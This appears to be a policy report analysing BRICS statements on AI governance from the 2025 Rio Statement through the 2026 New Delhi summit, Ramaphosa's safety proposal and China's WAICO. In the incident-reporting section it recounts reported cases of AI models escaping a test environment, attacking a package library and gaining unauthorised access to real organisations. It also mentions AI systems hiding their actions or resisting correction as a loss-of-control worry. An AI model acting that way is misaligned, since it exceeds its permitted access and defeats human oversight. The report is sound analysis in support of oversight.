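1. Multilateralism, legitimacy and digital sovereignty (three paragraphs)
2. Market regulation, data governance and access to technology (six)
3. Equity and sustainable development (five)
4. Ethical, trustworthy and responsible AI (five)
5. The road ahead (two)

Safety comes nineteenth out of 21 paragraphs. The order of a diplomatic text isn't a strict ranking, but the leaders also put their most forceful wording under the first heading. They wrote that countries must avoid fragmentation and duplication of global AI governance "at all costs", a phrase they did not use about any harm from AI. In the introduction, they warned that the spread of governance initiatives might widen a "legitimacy gap". They did not say who was responsible, but the criticism would fit the smaller groups and summits led by rich countries.

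The leaders wanted a single global framework under the United Nations, and also supported every country's right to write its own rules. These aims are compatible if the common framework requires little of each country. In four paragraphs, on openness, development projects, the environment and safety, the leaders added that countries should act in line with national priorities, laws or policies. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus* (Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, 2025), an analysis for the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil, observes that the leaders put the United Nations at the centre without specifying how the work there should operate.

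### What the 21 paragraphs are about

Sorting the titled paragraphs by main subject gives a rough measure of the leaders' priorities. This report counts a paragraph as "harm" if most of its text describes damage from AI or protection against it, as "access and development" if most is about obtaining AI, building it or benefiting from it, and as "sovereignty and institutions" if most is about who makes the rules. The classification is based on the text even when the title suggests a different subject. For example, the title of the education paragraph presents AI as a tool to transform learning, but the text is about the danger of relying on it too much and the skills people need to resist that.

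| Main subject | Paragraphs | Share of words |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: copyright, work, education, cultural inclusion, bias, human oversight, false content, safety, AGI | 9 | 45% |
| Access and development: competition, data, access to technology, openness, infrastructure, development projects, environment | 7 | 33% |
| Sovereignty and institutions: United Nations, cooperation with stakeholders, digital sovereignty, standards, next steps | 5 | 22% |

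The shares refer to about 1,900 words and leave out the introduction, which is mostly about development and governance.

Harm ranks first in this count, which is surprising because the statement opens its discussion of AI by calling it "a milestone opportunity". But the ranking depends on three paragraphs that were hard to classify. These cover copyright, cultural inclusion and AGI, and each also promotes access or growth. If they were counted under access and development instead, harm would fall to six paragraphs and about a third of the words, while access and development would rise to ten paragraphs and almost half the words. The count therefore can't settle which the leaders put first, but it makes it hard to argue that they ignored harm.

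The more robust result is that, outside the paragraphs on safety and AGI, the harms in the statement are mostly ones that people already experience and that build up through ordinary use. Those paragraphs, where one would look for catastrophic risk, make up about 9% of the statement's words.

### Safety, oversight and audits

The safety paragraph is titled "Safety and Trust must be Inherent to AI Systems". Its most important sentence commits countries to promoting innovation and access "while addressing both immediate and long-term risks". "Long-term risks" could include the loss of human control, and a government that wanted to raise the subject in BRICS could reasonably cite this phrase. But the leaders gave no example of a long-term risk, and a slow loss of jobs or skills would also fit.

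The leaders were clearer about misuse. They wanted developers to design AI systems to allow "effective detection and prevention of misuse", and listed fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. This is the closest the text comes to a technical safety requirement. It overlaps with the Bletchley Declaration on cybersecurity but omits biotechnology, the other main concern at Bletchley. The leaders also placed AI beside "other information and communications technologies", and seemed to treat the problem as a new form of computer crime.

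Under the Rio statement, countries are to address long-term risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations". Each government therefore decides which of these risks deserve attention and what to do about them. That is a weak basis for collective protection, because a dangerous model released in one country can do damage in all the others.

The passage on human oversight sounds stronger because the leaders wrote "we will", where much of the rest of the text has "should". They promised a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans", and said they would prioritize human supervision, transparent decisions and accountability. Taken literally, this rules out leaving the final decision on anything important to a machine. This is the closest the leaders came to addressing the problem of controlling AI.

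The leaders asserted human authority over AI without saying how to maintain it. Researchers who worry about loss of control ask how people would keep that authority over a system that is more capable than they are and might hide what it is doing or resist correction. An answer would include measures such as reliable ways to shut a system down, limits on what it can do unsupervised, and tests of whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching, none of which the leaders mentioned. They also expected AI to remain a "powerful tool" for people, which ignores the possibility that it stops behaving like one. Their promise doesn't cover weapons, where human authority over a machine can determine who is killed, because it is limited to civilian uses.

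The leaders asked for "independent audit mechanisms" in the context of discrimination, though the phrase would also fit into a strict safety law. The audits are meant to safeguard fairness, help set standards for assessing "risks from bias", and prevent exclusion. The leaders named women, minorities, people with disabilities, children and the elderly as the people biased systems tend to hurt most.

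Bias audits and tests for dangerous capabilities require different resources. An auditor of lending software might compare how often it rejects creditworthy applicants from two districts, which mainly requires good records of past decisions. Testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen requires specialists in biology, access to a version of the model without its safeguards, and secure premises. An institution built for bias audits could expand to run such tests, but only with different staff and powers.

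Rodrigues and colleagues compare the Rio Statement with a text on AI from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 countries that works on rights and freedoms online. They find that the coalition puts human rights at the centre and names risk assessments and due diligence as tools, whereas BRICS prioritises digital sovereignty and its members' political and economic strength. This is broadly right, but they understate how far BRICS went on assessment. Besides the standards on bias, the leaders wanted help for poorer countries to develop "risk management frameworks", although they presented even these as a means to adoption, with the purpose of helping countries "effectively leverage AI technologies".

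BRICS members do not seem to have put the audits into practice. In *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang (2026) was still recommending in May 2026 that members unify their frameworks for auditing algorithms and assessing risk, write technical guidelines they all recognise, and share checklists and enforcement cases. He also found that members had no consensus on AI's risks, ten months after their leaders had agreed to address long-term risks.

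### AGI as a problem of ownership

The two-sentence paragraph on AGI is titled "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI". In it, the leaders asked for ethical research and responsible deployment, "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth", especially in developing countries. They warned that AGI could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence" if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

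The mention of AGI matters because governments that disagree about a great deal accepted it as a real enough prospect to need a common policy. They did so at a higher level than the communications ministers who had listed "singularity" among their concerns in 2024. Rodrigues and colleagues rightly read the passage as an expression of concern about AGI.

But the leaders' concern about AGI is who owns it. They described a danger that arises even if AGI works exactly as its makers intend, because the makers are few and everyone else depends on them. This differs from loss of control, in which AGI does not do what its makers intend and it matters less who they are.

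The leaders' worry is serious. A company or government that controlled AGI, a machine able to do most intellectual work, could undercut foreign industries, set the price of access, or cut off a country that displeased it. Countries that already depend on foreign chips and cloud services have good reason to expect that they would depend on foreign AGI too. Such a concentration of power might also be very hard to reverse, which is part of what makes other AI risks severe.

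The two worries lead to different policies, however. Someone who fears concentration will want more countries to have AGI, and soon. Someone who fears loss of control will think that each additional developer adds another chance of a fatal mistake, and that competition gives developers a reason to neglect safety. That person might prefer a few closely supervised projects, or none until the technical problems are solved. The leaders did not discuss this conflict. "Prudent" might have covered both worries, but they proposed no threshold at which developers should stop, no tests before deployment and no limit on the pace of research.

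### Openness as a route to safety

The leaders encouraged open-source development to build capacity and improve safety. Open technology helps countries do research, protect data and build their own systems. Openness would also allow researchers, developers and organisations to "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to safe, secure, trusted, and transparent AI systems".

The safety argument for publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is roughly that more people can look for problems, and they don't all share the developer's interests. When a company offers a model only through its own service, outsiders can send it questions and read the answers, on terms that the company can change. If the company publishes the weights, researchers at a university in Addis Ababa or Brasília can run the model on the university's own machines, test it in local languages, examine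 its internal workings and publish the faults they find without asking permission. For countries with no influence over the leading companies, this may be the only form of inspection available.

The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. If researchers discover, a month after release, that a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, a company that runs the model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once. A company that released the weights can publish a safer version, but the old copies remain in use, with or without their safeguards. Scrutiny then reveals the fault to attackers as well as defenders, and attackers have no reason to switch to the safer version.

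Flaws are harder to find and fix in open-weight models than in ordinary open-source software. When volunteers fix a security flaw in a web browser, users have good reason to install the update, but someone who wants a model's dangerous abilities has reason to avoid an update that removes them. Published weights are also much harder to read than program code, so access to them doesn't guarantee that anybody will find the problem. If the developer keeps the training data secret, auditors also lack one of the best means of tracing bias.

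The objection is much stronger for frontier models than for small, specialised ones. A small model that recognises crop diseases, for example, could do little harm even if misused. The leaders encouraged "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", and most systems of that kind would probably be safe to release. The leaders did not distinguish these from frontier models, but they made their support for openness subject to national policies, which would allow a government to do so.

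The leaders' support for openness is also in tension with their own safety paragraph, in which they asked for systems designed to detect and prevent misuse. Detection is easiest for a company that runs a model itself, since it can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. The developer of an open model cannot see what people do with their copies. The leaders' view of AGI probably explains why this did not trouble them more. Open release directly reduces the danger if the main threat is that a few actors own the technology, but increases it if the main threat comes from criminals or from systems that nobody can control.

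### Results on the five questions

| Question | Result | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named? | No | Unspecified "long-term risks"; AGI as a cause of inequality and dependence |
| Testing of models required? | No | Independent audits for bias; design that helps to detect misuse |
| Incidents reported? | No | Tools to flag false content |
| Evaluating body created? | No | Support for the UN scientific panel |
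| Anything binding or verified? | No | A promise to promote the guidelines and remain open to revising them |

The Bletchley Declaration does better only on the first question. Six of the eleven countries on the official list of BRICS members, counting Saudi Arabia, had signed it, so unfamiliarity with the argument cannot explain why the Rio Statement omits catastrophic harm. Perhaps other members objected to including it, or the signatories preferred to use a BRICS text for subjects they thought Bletchley had neglected.

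In their general declaration, BRICS leaders praised cooperation between their national computer emergency response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, and welcomed negotiations on a memorandum between the teams. A duty to share reports of serious AI failures could have used the same channels, but the leaders did not link AI incidents to this cooperation.

The leaders did not give any BRICS body a task in the Rio Statement. The AI Study Group had just received its terms of reference, and in the general declaration the leaders looked forward to "concrete outcomes" from it and its three sister groups. They could have asked the Study Group for a method of auditing models or a list of long-term risks. Because no BRICS body is responsible for the guidelines, it would be hard to hold anyone accountable if nothing came of them.

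The five questions miss much of what the leaders wanted to protect. A developer could pass every safety test in the narrow sense with a model that it had trained on the work of unpaid writers, that put thousands of people out of work, that handled Amharic badly and that used scarce water to cool its computers. The leaders addressed all four problems:

- **Copyright.** They said that protection against unauthorised AI use "must be in place" and should allow for fair payment. They repeated the point in the general declaration, where they added that it should respect the needs of developing countries. Those countries have writers and musicians to protect, but they also have young AI companies that need cheap training material.
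- **Jobs.** They listed displacement, harder working conditions, more intense work and threats to workers' dignity. This is the longest paragraph, at 129 words against 72 for AGI.
- **Languages and culture.** They recognised that models can misuse or misrepresent knowledge and heritage that are scarce in training data, and called for multilingual datasets and local talent.
- **Energy and materials.** They wanted developers to minimise greenhouse gases, energy and water consumption, use of materials and electronic waste.

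Like the commitments on safety, these have no targets, deadlines or funding. Some also conflict with the leaders' other aims. The leaders wanted both more computing infrastructure in developing countries and a smaller environmental footprint for AI, and they left each government to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

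## The September 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi

When BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, they largely repeated what they had agreed on AI in Rio, but in far fewer words. They wanted wider access, trustworthy technology and some attention to risks, which they did not name. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, made the summit's most detailed safety proposal the day after the leaders adopted their declaration.

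### What the leaders agreed

The BRICS New Delhi Declaration has 140 paragraphs, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026). It has one main passage on AI and several shorter mentions under other subjects. The fullest press account of these, webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026), describes AI as "a key pillar" of the declaration, which seems an overstatement.

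In the main passage, the leaders recognised AI as an immense opportunity for economic growth and sustainable development. They wanted more international cooperation to improve access to AI resources, promote trustworthy AI technologies, foster science and innovation, and mitigate potential risks. They also supported using AI for growth and social good, and wanted more energy-efficient AI systems. They considered all this essential to a fair and prosperous future for every country, especially those in the Global South.

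The leaders gave no examples of potential risks. The phrase probably comes from the introduction to the Rio Statement, which says that global governance of AI should "mitigate potential risks" and meet the needs of all countries. The Rio Statement goes on to discuss fraud, bias, lost jobs and human oversight. In New Delhi the leaders committed to implementing it, so those paragraphs remain the group's agreed position.

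The foreign ministers had already made that commitment in September 2025, in a joint media statement from BRICS (2025), at a meeting that India chaired. The Rio Statement sets no deadlines and assigns no task to any BRICS body, so almost any national AI policy could count as implementation. The leaders could have addressed this in New Delhi by asking the AI Study Group to draft, for example, a common method for bias audits, but press accounts of the AI passages mention no such request.

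The leaders did encourage all members to nominate national branches for the study group's parent body, the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, according to People's Daily Online's Chinese summary, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026). Three years after Xi Jinping announced the study group, some members had apparently still not chosen the institutions that would do its work.

The AI passage in the Chinese state media summary covers the economic opportunity, the Global South and the leaders' recognition of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It omits the risks, the Rio Statement and the leaders' congratulations to India on the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Any summary of 140 paragraphs has to leave out a great deal, so the selection is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wanted. Still, the omission of risk suggests that the editors did not consider it central.

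### AI in the rest of the declaration

Elsewhere in the declaration, the leaders mostly described AI as a tool. They said it could help plan and manage electricity grids, absorb more renewable power and run energy systems more efficiently. They noted a BRICS centre that helps manufacturers adopt digital production and provides a place to exchange experience on AI. They also wanted AI to help countries prepare for future health emergencies. A day later, Ramaphosa raised the possibility that AI might help someone cause such an emergency.

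The leaders' language on harm is more specific when they discuss intellectual property. They repeated two points from the Rio Statement, one on fair payment for material that developers use to train AI and one on models that misrepresent knowledge and heritage. In education, they encouraged the safe, ethical and human-centred use of AI but did not explain how a school or ministry would judge whether a product met that description.

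The finance passage is the most interesting for safety. The leaders welcomed the sharing of experience on cybersecurity, AI and quantum computing. They acknowledged that the BRICS Rapid Information Security Channel and the BRICS Fintech Working Group assess the opportunities and risks of new technologies from the standpoint of emerging economies. They also stressed the value of annual cyber exercises. In their 2023 declaration, the leaders had supported similar work on cybersecurity without mentioning AI. The passage now includes AI explicitly, although the purpose is still to protect banks and payment systems.

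The leaders went furthest towards common rules in a passage on information and communication technology (ICT). *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026), from South Africa's government news agency SAnews, quotes their call for joint efforts against malicious software, cybercrime, disinformation and deepfakes. They also wanted "globally interoperable common rules and standards" for the security of ICT supply chains, and welcomed the start of a permanent United Nations mechanism on ICT and international security. So these governments can endorse global security standards and a standing international body when the subject is familiar, but on AI they asked only for cooperation.

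### How much was ready in May

Much of the AI wording seems to have existed four months earlier, when India hosted the BRICS foreign ministers on 14 and 15 May 2026. That meeting ended without a joint statement because members disagreed over the Iran war, according to an Al Jazeera report quoted in lcbackerblog's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). India published a "Chair's Statement and Outcome Document" instead. ATNews' *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs Adopt Joint Statement* presents the same 63-point document as a coordinated position of all the ministers, but the document's official title suggests a weaker commitment. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, so other governments can more easily disown parts of it.

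According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, the ministers highlighted AI's opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development and stressed cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. The leaders used much the same ideas in September, in nearly the same order. The war, not AI, had prevented a joint text in May, but by September every member had formally agreed to the AI wording.

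The leaders got past the war by letting each member keep its own position. In paragraph 28 they expressed deep concern about the Middle East, restated their "respective national positions" and urged restraint, according to the Chinese text in Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026). BRICS could acknowledge a disagreement about advanced AI in the same way. Members worried about loss of control could record that view without the others having to share it. There is no sign that any government asked for this.

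### Ramaphosa's warning, a day after adoption

Ramaphosa spoke about AI on Sunday 13 September, in a session on inclusive growth. He began with AI's benefits for medicine, education and farming, and then told the other leaders to listen to the people who build the most powerful systems. According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said these developers were warning of advanced cyber operations, help with biological weapons, autonomous action, manipulation, mass surveillance, disrupted employment and systems that people may find difficult to control.

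He said that technological capability must never move beyond "our capacity to understand it, supervise it and control it". He also said that South Africa agreed with industry leaders such as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government oversight. South Africa did not sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but its president has now named the same main dangers in front of BRICS leaders, in plainer language than the declaration used.

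The declaration does not mention Ramaphosa's proposal, but the other leaders were not rejecting his speech, because they adopted the text before he gave it. Hindustan Times' *What the BRICS New Delhi Declaration says on West Asia war, trade* (2026) had reported the adoption by 5.32 p.m. on Saturday.

On the present evidence, it is safer to say that the leaders never considered the proposal as a group than that they declined it. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) quotes Ramaphosa as saying "South Africa accordingly proposes", which sounds like a new proposal. But he might have used the same words if South African negotiators had already raised the idea during the drafting and failed to win agreement.

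### The five parts of the proposal

**Independent evaluation.** Ramaphosa wanted BRICS to establish "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation" of AI. This could mean a panel that reviews published research, or a laboratory that tests models before release. His comparison with aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power suggests he meant testing, since regulators in those industries examine individual products and can refuse to approve them. The leaders agreed to nothing similar in the declaration, where the nearest provisions are the general aim of trustworthy technology and the finance bodies' work on the risks of new technologies.

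A testing body would need access to the models. BRICS governments cannot order an American company to hand over an unreleased system, although they could make testing a condition of selling it in their own markets. A BRICS evaluator might therefore begin with open-weight models, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

**Human control.** Ramaphosa asked for "meaningful human-control principles" to back the mechanism. "Meaningful human control" is an established phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, where it means that a person must do more than press a button when prompted. This part of his proposal has the firmest basis in existing BRICS policy, because the leaders promised "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" in Rio and committed in New Delhi to implementing that text. South Africa could present the principles as a way to fill in the details of that promise.

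**Incident reporting.** The third part is "mandatory reporting of serious incidents". Recent events make a good case for it, because they show that without a duty to report, other countries depend on companies and journalists to learn of such incidents. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, two months before the Hugging Face incident. Reuters reported that attack on 11 September, more than three months after it happened.

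No published account of the declaration mentions a duty to report serious incidents. The Rapid Information Security Channel is the closest thing BRICS has, but it serves the financial sector. In the reported parts of the speech, Ramaphosa did not explain who would have to report, to whom, or what would make an incident serious. BRICS couldn't impose the duty on companies, so each member would have to pass its own law. The group could then pool the reports.

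Ramaphosa wanted "progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases". Under such a rule, a simple translation program might need only ordinary consumer protection, while a model that can break into well-defended networks would need tight security and outside testing before release. The leaders did not distinguish between models this way in the declaration, or in Rio, where they encouraged openness for small and large models alike. The rule also depends on the evaluation mechanism, since somebody has to measure a model's capabilities before deciding which safeguards apply.

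**Sovereign capacity.** Ramaphosa's last request was for "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies. This part fits the declaration best, because the leaders also wanted better access to AI resources. He asked for more than they did in one respect, since investment costs money and cooperation may not. "Simultaneous" is probably the most important word politically. Many developing countries suspect that safety rules will preserve the lead of those who already have the technology. Ramaphosa proposed building capacity and safeguards together, so that poorer countries would not have to complete one before starting the other.

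### Did BRICS miss the call to slow down?

Several heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development that month. According to an opinion piece by Mithun MK in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, Amodei wanted to slow gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Mithun MK complains that BRICS discussed how societies could adopt AI while the people building it warned that development had become reckless. In his view, the BRICS leaders recognised AI risks but offered "no restraint on frontier development", and treated safety as one item on a list with access, innovation and growth.

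This describes the declaration fairly, but it is less fair to the summit because he does not mention Ramaphosa, who had told the leaders to heed these same warnings and had cited Amodei by name. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), a story from the newspaper Daily Maverick, directly connects Ramaphosa's speech with the executives' call.

A defender of the summit could answer that officials settle such texts long beforehand, and there is good evidence for this. The AI wording resembles the May document, and the leaders counted more than four hundred meetings during India's year as chair, according to El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). In August, the Indian official Amit Agrawal said the ICT agenda alone had taken months of working group meetings, webinars and concept notes, according to IANS's *India to strengthen digital cooperation among BRICS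 members* (2026). A call made in September would have reached negotiators after most of the text was finished.

But negotiators could still change the text when governments cared enough, as they did with the language on the Middle East, which they settled only hours before the summit opened. The comparison is imperfect, because they had been arguing about the war for months and knew one another's limits, whereas a new position on frontier AI would have required every government to consult its ministries within days. Adding one sentence that noted the executives' warnings, or asked the AI Study Group to look into them, would have been much easier.

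The defence is also weaker for the July incidents than for the September call. OpenAI's disclosure came at least six weeks before the summit, while the working groups were still meeting. That was enough time to propose a line on AI systems that break into other people's computers, especially since the declaration already dealt with malicious software and cybercrime.

The drafting calendar explains much of the declaration's silence on the call to slow down, but it doesn't explain why leaders other than Ramaphosa failed to respond to the call in their own speeches. Mithun MK reports that Xi's main suggestion on AI was that BRICS members should work together on open-source models.

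They may have had reason to be cautious. The executives who wanted a slowdown run companies that are already ahead, and a pause could keep them there. Mithun MK also sees this danger and wants any pause to be temporary and verifiable, with wider access to computing and local-language systems. He proposes independent evaluators inside the companies, capability thresholds that would trigger more testing or a halt, and talks between India, the United States, China and other leading states. Most of this is close to Ramaphosa's plan. The main difference is the halt, which he did not propose in the reported parts of his speech.

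Mithun MK also doubts that BRICS is the right place to negotiate, and writes that the next step "does not require another summit paragraph". His doubt seems right for a pause, which would need the agreement of the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. It is less convincing for evaluation and incident reporting, which BRICS members could start among themselves.

### The five questions

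| Question | BRICS New Delhi Declaration | Ramaphosa's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named? | No: unspecified "potential risks" | Yes: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control |
| Testing of models required? | No | Partly: independent evaluation, but no stated duty on developers to submit models |
| Incidents reported? | No: information-sharing in finance only | Yes, and reporting would be mandatory |
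| Evaluating body created? | No | Yes, if the mechanism tests models |
| Anything binding or verified? | No | Partly: a reporting duty, with no stated means of enforcement |

The proposal does better than the Bletchley Declaration, which met only the criterion of naming severe risks. But the comparison is uneven, because many governments had to agree on the Bletchley text, while Ramaphosa spoke for one and did not need nine others to accept his wording. If BRICS took up his plan, "mandatory" would probably be the first word that members tried to weaken or remove.

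### After the summit, and China's turn in the chair

It is unclear whether any BRICS body has taken up Ramaphosa's proposal. The members' parliaments were a natural audience for it, because they would have to pass any law requiring companies to report incidents. They met in New Delhi on 27 October and issued a joint statement. On AI, IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) led with their support for equitable access for the Global South.

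The next real opportunity comes when China takes the chair on 1 January 2027. The leaders gave full support in the declaration to China's presidency and to a summit there that year, according to Guangming Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). China has already presented the group with a digital project, a cooperation network with an information portal. The leaders noted it in New Delhi but did not endorse it.

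China might be a better sponsor for Ramaphosa's plan than its emphasis on access suggests. Two months before he spoke, the Fudan University team had recommended common guidelines for assessing AI and joint research on loss of control. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported all five parts of his proposal.

Keeping a BRICS evaluator independent would be difficult. Many of the advanced models it could readily examine would be Chinese, so China would be organising the work while having the most to lose from a bad result. India, which has blocked Chinese apps on security grounds, would be unlikely to trust a Chinese-run evaluator, and Chinese developers might object to one run by another country. Using evaluators from several member countries to test open-weight models would avoid some of these problems, but South Africa would have to persuade China to put even that modest version on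 the agenda.

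## China's offer of open models, training and a new AI organisation

On 13 September 2026, Xi Jinping offered BRICS members help in using AI, promising an open-source AI zone, joint work on language models, and training. The same day, Ramaphosa asked BRICS to set up a body to evaluate AI. Xi's offer is part of a larger programme that includes a China-BRICS AI centre, thousands of training places for developing countries, and a new treaty organisation in Shanghai. Xi has spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, but so far the concrete parts of the programme are nearly all about access to AI.

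### The BRICS open-source zone

Xi (2026), in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, described the zone in one sentence, as the first of five initiatives. He said China would be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community", support cooperation in developing and applying large language models, hold seminars and training courses, and build an open ecosystem for AI.

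The official English text describes Xi's offer as a "community", but Xinhua's Chinese version uses *zhuanqu*, a dedicated zone or section. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) also uses "zone". "Community" suggests that developers from several countries would run the project together, but a *zhuanqu* can be just one section of a website, so the project might turn out to be a place where BRICS users download Chinese models.

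Xi did not name an operator, a budget or a starting date. He also set no safety conditions, such as a test that models must pass before entering the zone or a duty to warn users when a fault is found. His speech also had to cover trade, climate and international finance reform, and China can supply the details when it chairs BRICS in 2027. However, Ramaphosa mentioned safeguards on the same day.

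Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, writes that the pitch "did not carry the room", because the summit declaration does not mention it. That seems unfair, because Xi, like Ramaphosa, presented his idea the day after the leaders adopted the text. A better comparison is between Xi's offer and a phrase Stan quotes from the declaration, in which the leaders wanted wider access to AI "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". That condition is vague, but Xi's offer includes no such condition at all.

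It is unclear what the zone would add, since anyone can already download an open-weight model. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the American company Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, according to headlines published with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. But many countries lack the means to run such models. Even stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty times what a well-equipped laptop has. The training courses and joint development could therefore be more useful to a poor country than the models. Computing power would be more useful still, but Xi did not promise any for the zone.

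### The BRICS centre and the training places

Xi announced the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center at the Kazan summit in 2024. The centre has been working for some time, so its record is easier to check than the zone's. Xu Shan, an expert at the centre, told the state newspaper China Daily that it has held 55 events matching AI companies with customers or partners and trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries (*BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules*, 2026). That is fewer than two officials per country on average, so the training probably works better as an introduction than as a way to build a regulator. The 58 countries also far outnumber BRICS members and partners combined.

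Xu said cooperation could bring benefits such as pest detection for remote farms, help with diagnosis in small hospitals, and services in minority languages. She described no safety work. Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology gave a reason BRICS might prefer this focus. He argued that debates about AI governance have concentrated on security risks and neglected the development gap, and that the crucial question is how all countries can get and use AI "before discussing its regulation".

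The order he suggests weakens a government's bargaining power. A health ministry that installs a diagnostic system in every district hospital before asking how to check its errors will find it expensive to change supplier or demand a better product. But officials who have never used a system are poorly placed to regulate it, which is the best argument for beginning with training.

China made its largest promises in July 2026, two months before the BRICS summit. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. He also promised 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, and said China would develop AI application centres with six regional and political groups: BRICS, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African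 Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO).

If China spread its five thousand training places evenly over some 130 developing countries, each would get only seven or eight a year. MAZU might do more good per dollar. It protects people from storms and floods, but not from AI, so it is a safety measure only in the everyday sense.

The SCO is a security and economic group of ten Eurasian countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. In their Tianjin declaration of September 2025, its leaders upheld every country's equal right to develop and use AI and promised to work together to prevent its risks. This is close to the BRICS position, as expected given how much the memberships overlap. An application centre is a natural way to advance the right to develop and use AI, but it does little to prevent the risks.

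### What China says about risk

In the Shanghai speech Xi was much clearer about danger than in New Delhi. He wanted countries to have laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he also called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". BRICS leaders have never said this much together, and in Rio they promised human authority over AI without mentioning that people might lose it.

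In the same passage Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that Chinese officials usually direct at American limits on technology exports. He therefore treats protection from other countries' security policies as part of security. That concern is reasonable for a government that cannot buy the best chips, but it makes it harder to tell which kind of security a Chinese proposal is meant to serve.

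When Xi spoke to the BRICS leaders eight weeks later, he repeated the offer of models but not the warnings. The most likely reason is that a speaker has less time for AI at a general summit than at an AI conference, and there is no sign that he had changed his mind.

China's most detailed international proposal on testing is a year older. It appears in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the 2025 conference in Shanghai. One of the plan's 13 points covers safety and calls for timely risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, a system for testing and evaluating risks, and the sharing of information about threats. Ramaphosa's proposal has similar provisions for evaluation, incident reporting and safeguards that increase with capability. But China addressed its plan to the world in general and made nobody responsible for carrying it out. Most of the other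 points concern infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu explained in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* that WAICO initially planned to start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

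Representatives of 29 countries signed the new AI organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They wanted to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, Xinhua counted 38 founding members.

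At least seven BRICS members have signed. Besides Iran, they are China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to The Week (2026), an Indian magazine. India had not joined, which The Week called a "peculiar position" for the country then chairing BRICS. On the first day of the New Delhi summit, Xi invited the other BRICS members to take part, according to Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026). No Western country was among the founders, and India's World expected none to join.

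Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, identifies four purposes of WAICO in his article-by-article analysis of the agreement. The first three are to make people-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation in a fair and open environment, and narrow the gap in access. The fourth is to address risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Like the Rio Statement, the agreement covers only civilian AI.

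The organisation's functions are to match supply with demand, build capacity, coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage joint science and open-source work, promote global governance in step with the United Nations, and cooperate with other international bodies. The list does not include testing models or collecting accident reports, though members could treat both as part of coordinating rules and standards.

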